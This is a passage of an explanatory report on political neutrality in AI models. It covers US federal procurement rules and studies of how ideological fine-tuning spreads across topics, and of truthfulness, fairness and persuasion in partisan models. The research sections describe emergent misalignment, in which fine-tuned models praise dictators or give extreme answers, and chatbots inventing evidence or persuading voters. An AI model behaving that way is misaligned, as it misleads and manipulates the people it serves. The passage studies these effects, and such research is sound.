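The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the government, turned the principles into a standard contract clause. It published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, and the wording changed substantially before the final version.

| Date | Document | Wording on ideology | Enforcement |
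|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Executive order | No "ideological dogmas such as DEI"; no intentional partisan judgements unless users request them or can readily see them | If an agency ends a contract for noncompliance, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model |
| December 2025 | Budget office memo | The same, without DEI | Vendors supply documents; agencies can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation |
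| March 2026 | GSA's first draft | Names "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion"; bans intentional partisan judgements with no exception for users | The government may test the model at any time and keep its tests secret |
| October 2026 | GSA's final clause | Drops the ban; requires "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend use at any time |

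Without the exception, the first draft's ban, read literally, might have covered an argument against a new regulation even if an official had requested the argument to prepare a reply. The secret tests were also a problem for vendors, because a company can't correct a slant or dispute the finding without knowing how the government measured it. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the June draft required the government to reveal its methods if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against a contractor.

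Companies still objected to the June draft. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics, and the draft's "unbiased AI principles" were one of the main complaints, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The phrase has mostly disappeared from the final clause, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A contractor must still tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias, but if the government ends a contract because of a violation, the contractor's liability for removal costs is now capped at 25% of the order. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and the GSA still has to put it through formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

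On 20 October, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent officials templates for documenting and enforcing the Unbiased AI Principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Officials may adapt the wording to each purchase, so two vendors with the same model could face different neutrality terms depending on which agency buys it.

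Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon earlier in 2026 was about a separate matter. Among other conditions, it objected to letting the government use a model for any "lawful Government purpose", as Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) explains.

### A buyer's right or political pressure?

Supporters of the order see it as a purchasing decision. In it, Trump accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, but says it has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas". Taxpayers of every party pay for these models, and civil servants may use them to draft letters and summarise evidence. Few people would want a party's press office to do that work for a department. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract and still sell to everyone else.

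Critics doubt that the government can apply such a standard without imposing its own politics. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that called the June draft's principles technically infeasible, poorly defined and vulnerable to political misuse. It argued that requiring models to meet undefined standards of neutrality could make them less accurate and less safe. Corynne McSherry, the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts that the government should test models for bias. But she told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", because an administration could decide that certain content is ideological and refuse to work with companies whose models produce it.

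If a later president kept the order but replaced "DEI" with "Christian nationalism", many of the current order's supporters would probably say, with some justification, that the government was using contracts to punish an opinion. By the same standard, the current order's choice of example is political pressure, even if some of the incidents behind it were real failures. The critics' objection is much weaker against a demand that vendors disclose their system prompts and test results, since any administration could make that demand of any vendor.

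The final GSA clause is closer to that second kind of rule. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that it offers less opportunity for "political weaponization" than earlier versions, although an official could still use it to coerce a vendor. The clause gives that official considerable power because it combines the right to suspend a model at any time with a test for undefined content.

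Government contract terms could affect the models that the public uses, because a company may find it cheaper to train one model for everybody than to keep a separate version for the government. Axios reports that companies were already adjusting their policies to satisfy Republican complaints before Trump signed the order. Some of the change would therefore have happened without the order.

### Doing without a single referee

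If neither a company nor a government should define neutrality alone, one option is to require disclosure. Trump's order already relies on this, since vendors can meet its requirement to be open about ideological judgements by publishing the system prompt, the specifications or the results of evaluations. People can then see what a developer did without having to agree on what neutral means. However, vendors write their own disclosures, so disclosure works best where a professional buyer or an independent tester checks them.

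Another option is to let users choose how a model behaves. OpenAI doubts that a single set of behaviours will ever suit everyone, so it invests in personalisation. Without the rule against guessing a user's preferences, personalisation could become Fisher and colleagues' reflective neutrality, in which each user hears their own views repeated. OpenAI also concedes that defaults are powerful. Many people never change their settings, so somebody still has to decide what the model does for them.

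Outside panels could help set models' default behavior. OpenAI collected the views of more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave, turned them into guidelines, and revised the Model Spec after internal reviews. Participants often agreed with the existing text. OpenAI kept the final decision, so the participants' role was advisory.

A stronger version would give the panel a vote. An American panel might have equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents, and adopt a rule only if a majority of each group approved. This would apply Stray's idea of approval from all sides to the rules instead of the answers. Democrats on such a panel would almost certainly have rejected the wording "such as DEI", and Republicans could have blocked a rule that treated their position on immigration as outside reasonable debate. But the panel could deadlock on the topics that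 need a rule, and whoever selects the groups would be making the political choice. An American panel would also have little standing to set the defaults for users in India.

Competition between models, which Fisher and colleagues call neutrality through diversity, avoids the need for an agreed definition. Vought's memo partly allows for this, since agencies can ask vendors for tools that compare outputs from several models. An official who asks three models the same question about immigration can see which arguments one of them leaves out. But the comparison helps only if the models differ, and a standard clause in every federal contract gives vendors a reason to make them more alike.

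## What does fine-tuning on one ideology do to the rest of a model?

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on partisan answers about one political topic at a time (*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*). The models' answers on other topics usually moved in the same direction. For example, GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race.

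That training data was about political disputes, but Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* that much milder material has a similar effect. They call it ideological generalisation, the spread of a political lean from the narrow subject of the training data to subjects the data never covers. A party that fine-tunes a chatbot on its economic policy may therefore get one that also expresses opinions on crime and education, which may not match the party's.

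### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham and colleagues took 200 questions about economics and gave each a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer, all in dry academic prose. One question was what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. In the right-leaning answer, taxes on consumption are better because taxes on capital and company profits discourage investment. In the left-leaning answer, taxes on capital income and wealth are better because the richest people have so much of both. The balanced answer is that efficiency has to be weighed against fairness and the cost of administration. All the answers are about economics, and an academic could defend any of them.

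They trained a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers. Then they asked the three copies and the original model about other subjects, and used GPT-4.1 as a judge to score each response from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a question *p* and a dimension of opinion *k*, such as criminal justice, the shift is

Δₖ(*p*) = s̄ₖ(*p*, tuned model) − s̄ₖ(*p*, original model)

where s̄ₖ is the mean score of several responses to the same question. A negative shift is a move to the right, and a positive one is a move to the left.

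On the 25 economics questions kept out of the training data, the original model had a mean score of 0.54, slightly left of the middle of the scale. The right-leaning copy scored 0.31, a shift of −0.23, and the left-leaning copy scored 0.80, a shift of +0.26.

The training was meant to shift the copies on economics, but they also shifted on ten subjects that the data didn't cover, including the environment, education and history before 1900. The average shift on these subjects was −0.19 for the right-leaning copy and +0.17 for the left-leaning one, between two thirds and four fifths of the shift on economics. The right-leaning copy shifted most on criminal justice (−0.32) and least on cultural taste (−0.13). The left-leaning copy shifted more evenly, by between +0.15 and +0.23 on every subject.

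Everyday preferences, such as those about holidays and food, changed too. These results are less certain, because a judge has to decide what counts as a right-wing holiday. Answers to questions with no obvious cultural associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed, and the copies scored within a point of the original on a maths test, so the training had not just damaged the model in general.

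Fine-tuning even changed choices between physical directions. Asked whether to turn left or right, the original model chose right about 45% of the time, the right-leaning copy 49% and the left-leaning copy 36%. Neither kind of training affected choices between east and west. Some of the spread may therefore come from word associations rather than political views, and Graham and colleagues think the effect on turning may be shallow.

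### Extreme answers to open questions

An average shift of −0.19 could mean that every answer moved a little or that a few moved a lot. Graham and colleagues asked every model eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", collected 20 answers to each, and had a judge mark which were extreme. The original GPT-4.1 gave no extreme answers, while the right-leaning copy gave them 28% of the time. The copy's rate was 70% on the question about Jewish people and 45% on the one about Black people, but zero on those about gay marriage and women in leadership. The 28% estimate is rough because there were only eight questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 48%.

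The figure also depends on what counts as extreme. The researchers' printed examples of extreme outputs include the claim that low-skilled immigration lowers native workers' wages and costs the state money for decades, which many mainstream conservatives would accept. Other examples are far outside the mainstream, such as the claim that genes explain most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people, which the original model dismissed. A language model again judged the answers, although the researchers read every answer it flagged and largely agreed.

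Only 1% of the left-leaning copy's answers to the open questions were extreme, but this doesn't show that left-wing training is safer. All eight questions concern race, religion, migration, sex or gender, where extreme answers usually come from the far right. None is about landlords, the police or the rich. On a separate set of 85 prompts that probe far-left views, including support for revolutionary violence, the left-leaning copy's extremity score rose from 0.11 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

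The right-leaning copy's score on those far-left prompts also rose, to 0.31, which a move to the right can't explain. Part of the change may come from a general loss of the caution GPT-4.1 acquired in its original training, which would make the copy easier to push in any direction.

### Office advice and country music

Few companies train a model on essays about tax theory, so Graham and colleagues also tried material closer to ordinary business use. One set contained 50 questions and answers about hiring, performance reviews and workplace conflicts, written in the voice of a human resources consultant. When a manager considers ordering everyone back to the office, the consultant warns that this would burden carers and disabled employees, and suggests letting each team decide.

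Training on this set shifted the model by +0.15 on average across the ten subjects, about 90% as far as training on left-leaning economics did. The data was not neutral, since its answers trace individual complaints to systemic causes and stress inclusion. But a company could adopt that style for its staff without wanting a chatbot that also leans left on criminal justice. Two sets of 62 practical questions about topics such as pricing and investment also shifted the model, by −0.14 for the set with right-leaning answers and +0.13 for the set with left-leaning answers.

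Musical taste had at least as much effect as economics. In one set of 100 questions about music, the speaker prefers country, and in a matching set the speaker prefers hip-hop, pop and indie. Training on the country set moved GPT-4.1 by about −0.22 across the ten subjects, further than right-leaning economics did, and training on the other set moved it by about +0.15. After the country set, 51% of the answers to the eight open questions were extreme. Some of the training answers hint at more than music, though, such as one that recommends classics for children partly because the lyrics "aren't filthy".

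### What a prompt can reproduce

Graham and colleagues tested whether a few examples in a prompt would change the model as much as fine-tuning did. If so, fine-tuning would only reveal associations that anyone could bring out with a prompt. They put five of the training examples in the system prompt of the original GPT-4.1 and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics.

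On economics, right-leaning examples in the prompt shifted the answers by −0.22, almost as much as fine-tuning did (−0.23). On the ten other subjects, left-leaning examples shifted the answers by about +0.15 on average, which is most of the shift from fine-tuning, but right-leaning examples shifted them by only about −0.01. On criminal justice, right-leaning examples moved the model slightly to the left, while fine-tuning on the same material moved it well to the right.

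They recommend such a prompt as a quick preview of what fine-tuning will do. That seems reasonable for the left-leaning data, but with the right-leaning data it would have led a developer to wrongly expect almost no change outside economics. GPT-4.1 already leans left, which may explain the difference. Examples that agree with that lean can easily shift its answers on other topics when placed in a prompt, while examples that oppose it may need actual training to do so.

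An earlier experiment also found that instructions have less effect than fine-tuning. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, used politicians' recorded statements, party manifestos and bills in Congress to train three open models to take one of five positions, from the progressive left to the conservative right. The fine-tuned models could express the differences between neighbouring positions, and explicitly instructing them to adopt a position added little. Because the data covered many political topics, the experiment doesn't show how far a lean learned on one subject spreads to others.

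The method an operator uses to hard-code a political line therefore affects more than cost. Fine-tuning may change the model's answers on subjects the operator never thought to check.

### Balanced data moves the model too

Fine-tuning on balanced answers also changed the model's politics. After fine-tuning on 200 balanced economics answers, GPT-4.1 moved to the right on all ten other subjects. The average shift was small, about −0.05, but it reached −0.11 on criminal justice and −0.10 on the environment. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with the original model.

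Another possible explanation is that the balanced data removed part of an existing left lean, since the original model scored 0.54 on the held-out economics questions and the balanced copy scored 0.50, the middle of the scale. That can't be the whole explanation, because the balanced copy's extremity score on 85 prompts that probe far-right views rose from 0.09 to 0.28, the same as the right-leaning copy's. The balanced copy gave no extreme answers to open questions, so it seems only to have become easier to push towards extreme answers.

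The team then repeated the training on Gemma-3, a smaller open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. The table gives the average shift on subjects outside the training data.

| Training data | GPT-4.1 | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| Balanced economics | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Country music fan | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Hip-hop, pop and indie fan | +0.15 | +0.02 |
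| Workplace advice | +0.15 | +0.05 |

Fine-tuning on the balanced answers moved Gemma further to the right than fine-tuning on the right-leaning ones did. Accurate answers about food safety, which have no evident politics, moved it by −0.03. By this measure, the effect of right-wing economics on Gemma is hard to distinguish from a drift that other fine-tuning also causes. The left-leaning result is more convincing because it goes against that drift.

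The right-leaning data had a larger effect in a test that didn't use a judge. Gemma had to choose between a left-coded and a right-coded option in 159 questions. It chose the left-coded option 39% of the time before training, 46% after training on left-leaning economics, 32% after balanced economics and 21% after right-leaning economics. The two tests also gave different results for the original Gemma, which the judge rated as leaning slightly left but which chose the right-coded option more often here.

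Adding neutral data partly reduces the spread. Graham and colleagues mixed the 200 economics answers with 200 ordinary ones about programming, productivity and practical tasks. The left-leaning copy's shift roughly halved, to +0.10, but remained measurable on all ten subjects. The right-leaning copy's shift fell to −0.02 and was measurable only on the environment and science. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's left lean, because dilution weakens the effect of training more when the training opposes that lean. Companies often fine-tune on larger and more varied datasets, so the undiluted results probably overstate what a typical company would see.

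### Does the model take on a character?

If fine-tuning a model on arguments about capital taxes also shifts its answers on criminal justice, the shift needs explaining, because those arguments don't mention prisons. The most developed explanation is that the model infers a persona, a character that shapes its answers on all subjects. Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), an essay from Anthropic. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of people, real and fictional, so a model learns to simulate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. Each training example is then evidence about what kind of character would have written it.

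On this account, a writer who opposes taxes on capital is more likely than average to favour long prison sentences, because the two opinions often appear together in the text the model learned from. Training a model on the first opinion therefore makes it more likely to express the second. Harmless training examples can also be evidence about the character. Marks and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds. The model then gave the number of American states as 38, as if it were the 19th century.

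Much of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators in answers unrelated to code. When they presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the difference must come from what the examples imply about their author.

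Researchers have also looked for these characters inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept) for several misaligned characters. Strengthening one of them, the "toxic persona", made a model misbehave more, and weakening it made the model misbehave less. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended this work to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features made models that had behaved well give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

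This leaves open whether fine-tuning creates such a character or uses one that already exists. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, examined a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen before any further training. The model processed the same responses twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful, so the difference in its internal activity reflected only the description. In each of four unrelated domains, a few directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional internal space captured most of this difference. The directions from different domains overlapped hundreds of times more than random ones would.

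These shared directions form the persona subspace. When Nadaf blocked it during fine-tuning on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Blocking a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised misalignment from zero to as much as 45.4%.

This is good evidence that the narrow training worked through something the model already had. However, the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may have removed its ability to represent any reckless character, rather than only stopping the training from affecting its other behavior. The experiment also used a single model and tested a reckless character rather than a left-wing or right-wing one.

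The most direct evidence of how political fine-tuning changes a model internally comes from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*. For each of six topics, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the same small model, then compared the activity of the two versions' neurons, the small units that make up the network. About 4% of the neurons differed strongly on all six topics, and under 1% differed only on particular topics. When they copied the activity of the neurons that differed on all six topics from a right-leaning version into the original model, its answers moved right across the topics. Copying the activity of the neurons specific to one topic mostly affected answers on that topic.

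They then froze the general neurons while training on a single topic and reported that the spread to other topics fell by about 20% on average in each of four models. In one of them, the reduction ranged from nearly half after training on crime to 8% after training on science. Either much of the spread does not depend on general neurons, or the method misses many of them.

Graham and colleagues' results give some indirect support to the persona account. Rewriting the right-leaning economics answers in ChatGPT's usual friendly style, while keeping their content, reduced the rate of extreme answers to open questions from 28% to 2%. This fits the persona account because the usual style gives the model less reason to infer a new speaker. A change of voice alone could also have a large effect. Fine-tuning on accurate food safety answers written in the tone of a wellness magazine made the model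 more credulous about subjects as distant as architecture and hiring.

Asking a model to adopt a persona can shift its political answers without further training. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave seven open models about 200,000 invented personas to adopt and measured their answers on the Political Compass. Larger models showed wider and more polarised shifts. So models connect personal characteristics with political opinions, but it is unclear how much fine-tuning relies on those connections.

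### Results that don't fit

A simple persona account predicts that a model trained to favour Southern sports teams will become more conservative. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested this by training one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states. Each copy was trained on fewer than 100 examples, all answering the same question. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, and chose nine political questions in advance.

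Both copies changed a lot, but in much the same way. On a scale from 0 to 9, the original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 and for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 5. Both copies sometimes gave gay marriage a 1 and often gave ICE a 0. They supported gun rights more than the original model did, yet they also supported abortion. When Terry asked them to explain their ratings, some replies made no sense, such as the coastal copy's explanation for giving abortion a 9, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

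Terry offers two explanations. The original model normally denies having opinions, and the training may have taught it to state them. Or the training may have made the model less coherent, so that some of the new opinions are noise.

A favourite team is weak evidence of anyone's politics, so the persona account should predict a small change, but these changes were large. The account can also be made to fit many results afterwards. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music, it moved right on relationships and left on the environment. They explain that a music professor doesn't fit neatly with right-wing politics. That is plausible, but they could have given an equally plausible explanation if the model had moved right on everything. Predictions made in advance, like Terry's, are a harder test of the account.

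The account also doesn't easily explain Kamal and colleagues' Political Compass results, in which non-political data shifted the scores about as often as political data, and more often for Llama 3. Those shifts could be a by-product of optimisation, since training adjusts whatever parts of the network help with the narrow task, and some of those parts also control unrelated behaviour. But a by-product unrelated to content can't explain why Graham and colleagues' left-leaning and right-leaning answers moved GPT-4.1 in opposite directions. Both processes may be at work, and the balanced data gives a rough idea of how much of the shift doesn't depend on which side the training data favours.

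Most of the measurements also use language models as judges. GPT-4 both wrote the partisan answers in Chen and colleagues' experiment and judged the results, although people and other models largely agreed with its judgments. Zhang and colleagues allowed their judge only two labels, left and right, so a neutral answer had to count as one or the other. Graham and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge copies of itself, and they acknowledge that a judge's political bias may affect its scores.

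To check the judge, they gave the models 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and measured how closely the answers matched those of Democrats and Republicans. The original GPT-4.1 was closer to Democrats by 0.047. The gap grew to 0.072 after fine-tuning on left-leaning economics and shrank to 0.008 after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics. Both changes are in the same direction as the judge's results, but they are small. On this test the right-leaning copy looks almost balanced between the parties, yet it gave extreme answers to more than a quarter of the open questions, so a survey score near the middle doesn't rule out extreme views.

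These studies also tested few models. Graham and colleagues tested two, neither of which reasons at length before it answers, and Terry and Nadaf each tested one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, give a reason not to extrapolate. They measured how 57 personal attributes in a prompt, such as willingness to take risks, changed the answers of seven small models before and after fine-tuning. When they used the pattern from one model to predict the effects of fine-tuning on another, 40 of 42 predictions were worse than those made with a single multiplier for all attributes.

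That work studied personas in prompts, not in training data, but the large gap between GPT-4.1 and Gemma-3 suggests the same conclusion. A developer who fine-tunes another model on a party's economic policy can't predict the side effects from the results for either one, and has to test the new model on subjects far from economics.

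## Does a one-ideology model stay capable, truthful and fair, and does it sway its users?

A model can follow its doctrine on every subject and still reason badly, repeat falsehoods or insult people who vote for the other side. Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026) tested for all three problems in *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*. They used system prompts to make seven models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4.1, act as a left-wing or right-wing person, a method they call role-playing. They also tested fine-tuned versions of Mistral and Meta's Llama 3 8B, which makes nine set-ups.

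### Four tests taken from Habermas

The tests are based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action, which describes when an argument is legitimate. In his account, a speaker who wants to reach an understanding with others claims that the statement is true, that the speaker sincerely means it, and that it respects shared social norms. He calls attempts to influence people by means that don't rest on reasons "strategic action."

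Korver and colleagues measured each claim. For truth, they counted how many questions about common misconceptions a model answered acceptably. For norms, which they called fairness, they compared how it wrote about liberals and conservatives. For sincerity, which they called effectiveness, they measured how closely its answers matched the ideology they had assigned. They also measured persuasiveness, meaning how far a model's argument changes readers' opinions. They regard influence as manipulation when the argument doesn't meet the other three conditions.

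The parallel with sincerity is the weakest. For Habermas, sincere speakers honestly express their own view. A model told to play a right-wing person scores well here if it stays in character, but that shows consistency rather than sincerity. Telling users about the instruction would be closer to what he meant.

Role-play prompts and fine-tuning both moved the models in the intended direction. The role-playing versions of Llama and Mistral tended to end up further left than the fine-tuned ones, whichever side they were playing. Korver and colleagues think this is because a prompt leaves the model's original left lean in place.

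### Fine-tuning and logic

Korver and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models multiple-choice questions on formal logic and logical fallacies from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Original | Tuned left | Tuned right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.10% | 51.21% | 60.93% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.62% | 45.01% | 26.59% |

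The right-wing Mistral did hardly better than guessing. But the right-wing Llama lost almost nothing, while the left-wing Llama lost ten points. If one ideology were bad for logic, both Mistral and Llama should have lost more points when tuned to it.

The training data is a more likely cause. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda built it for *PoliTune* (2024), starting with posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. A larger Llama model filtered the posts and wrote an instruction for each. It then wrote one answer that expressed the ideology and one that opposed it, and the small models learned to prefer the first. Agiza and colleagues avoided using the posts themselves as answers, because poorly argued text can make a fine-tuned model unreliable.

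Even with cleaner prose, the pairs could teach more than politics. One instruction in the right-leaning set is a question about how the writer makes sure that sources on geopolitical history are credible. The preferred answer relies on conservative think tanks, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected answer recommends comparing several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking websites. A model trained on this pair learns which outlets to favour, but also to avoid answers that compare sources. The developers could have taught the same politics with a conservative answer that compared sources.

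Korver and colleagues also blame the quality of the data, which nobody had checked for factual accuracy, and note that it all came from one source. They didn't fine-tune a copy on non-political text in the same way, so some of the loss may be a side effect of fine-tuning small models on any text.

Careful training can avoid this damage. When Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on one-sided but defensible economics, its score on GSM8K, a school maths test, barely changed. Their most degraded model was trained on false claims about food safety. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4.1 is much stronger than Mistral 7B and school maths is not formal logic. But they suggest that a party could tune a model to an accurate, well-written manifesto without the model losing much reasoning ability.

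### Fewer true answers on sensitive subjects

To test truthfulness, Korver and colleagues used 259 questions from TruthfulQA, a set written to catch models that repeat popular falsehoods. Ninety were politically sensitive, such as which country Barack Obama was born in, and 169 tested general political knowledge in areas such as law and economics. A program compared each response with lists of acceptable and undesirable answers and labelled it according to the closest match.

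The right-wing role-playing versions did worse than the originals on the sensitive questions, particularly those about religion and conspiracies. Right-wing fine-tuning tended to lower scores further, with the largest drop in Mistral. Among the left-wing versions, the fine-tuned ones did better on these questions than the role-playing ones.

Korver and colleagues summarise this as a trade-off between strong alignment and truth. However, their alignment scale runs from left to right, so the correlations of −0.51 to −0.60 mean that models further to the right were less accurate on sensitive questions. They do not show that accuracy was lower in more partisan models on either side. Accuracy on general political knowledge had almost no correlation with alignment.

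A model that acts as "a right-wing person" may also imitate a stereotype who believes conspiracy theories, which a conservative think tank would not want from its chatbot. But the same asymmetry appeared in a larger experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, in which chatbots argued for election candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Although all the chatbots were told to stick to facts, those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that the cause is an imbalance in what the models know. If the training text contains fewer good arguments for one side, a model may be more likely to invent evidence for it.

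A model can also fail to be truthful by leaving a user's false belief uncorrected. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 50 pieces of marketing advice for food supplements. Research supported every claim, but the writer chose only claims that helped sell the product. The tuned model pushed back less on dangerous delusions, scoring 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 for the original model. A party that trained its chatbot only on true and flattering facts might have the same problem, though the data in this study was about supplements.

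### How the models wrote about the other side

In one fairness test, models completed sentences about 40 invented Americans. One is Marisol, "a liberal 26-year-old Latina marketing associate in Miami". Each model saw the same person described once as liberal and once as conservative. If *P* is the share of positive completions and *N* the share of negative ones, the sentiment score is

*S* = 10*P* − 10*N*

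and the gap is the score for conservatives minus the score for liberals. With a gap of 3.25, the balance of positive over negative completions is 32.5 percentage points better for the side the model favours, although nothing about the people has changed except the label.

In another test, models completed sentences about famous politicians, and other models scored the anger in the completions from 0 to 10. In both tests, a negative number in the table means that the model treated conservatives worse.

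| Model and method | Ordinary people, left version | Ordinary people, right version | Politicians (anger), left version | Politicians (anger), right version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | −0.50 | +1.00 | −2.74 | −0.27 |
| Llama 3, role-playing | −1.62 | +1.50 | −4.20 | +0.17 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | −1.25 | +0.50 | −1.07 | −0.19 |
| Mistral, role-playing | −3.25 | +2.50 | −0.99 | −0.22 |

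The original models had gaps between 0 and −1.25 for ordinary people, so most of the unfairness came with the ideology. Both left-wing and right-wing versions were unfair. GPT-4.1 had a gap of −3.25 when it played a left-winger and +3.38 when it played a right-winger. With politicians, the left-wing version showed the stronger bias in all nine set-ups, but that may depend partly on which politicians the researchers chose.

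Korver and colleagues conclude that role-playing models are more hostile to opponents than fine-tuned ones. This holds for both Llama and Mistral when the opponents are ordinary people. For anger at politicians, only Llama clearly supports the conclusion, since Mistral's role-playing and fine-tuned left-wing versions were nearly equal. The difference is still surprising, because a prompt usually changes a model's politics less than training does. One possible reason is that an instruction to be "a left-wing person" produces a caricature, while a fine-tuned model has seen many examples of how a left-winger should write. The anger scores are also rough, as they correlated only moderately (0.47) with human ratings.

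### Do people change their minds?

Korver and colleagues also showed 192 Americans arguments written by the models and asked for their opinions before and after reading. Models that wrote angrier text tended to change opinions more. But the study had no control group, and its sample was small for comparing so many models.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied people who used a chatbot for help, rather than people who read a single argument. They gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without saying that it might be biased. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On subjects that liberals usually support, people in either party who used the conservative version had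 about four times the odds of a larger shift to the right, compared with users of the neutral one. On those subjects, the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, apparently because the neutral version had already moved people to the left.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. The conservative version emphasised security and the liberal one fairness, but both used much the same persuasion techniques.

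Fisher and her colleagues studied small groups and measured opinions only immediately afterwards. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. In an average version of the set-up, they moved 9.4 points towards the statement compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points, and those who had started out opposed by 26.5.

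A small organisation could achieve much of this. The researchers trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. Using it to choose replies raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Voters' choice of candidate moved less. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and paired each with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After three rounds of messages, support moved by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, which Vargiu and Nai say is more than the average effect of political advertising. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris and Harris supporters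 more than two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, opponents of the chatbot's candidate shifted by around ten points, in samples that Scientific American puts at about 1,500 and 2,100 people.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven commercial models on 19,145 Americans. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees was 20.3 percentage points higher than in a comparison group after a conversation with a model, and 13.5 points higher after a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The models wrote hundreds of words per conversation, which allowed more argument than the video. In the first of the two experiments, all four models carried out the persuasion task every time. An operator who wants a partisan persuader can therefore prompt an ordinary assistant instead of training a new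 model.

### Facts that persuade and facts that are wrong

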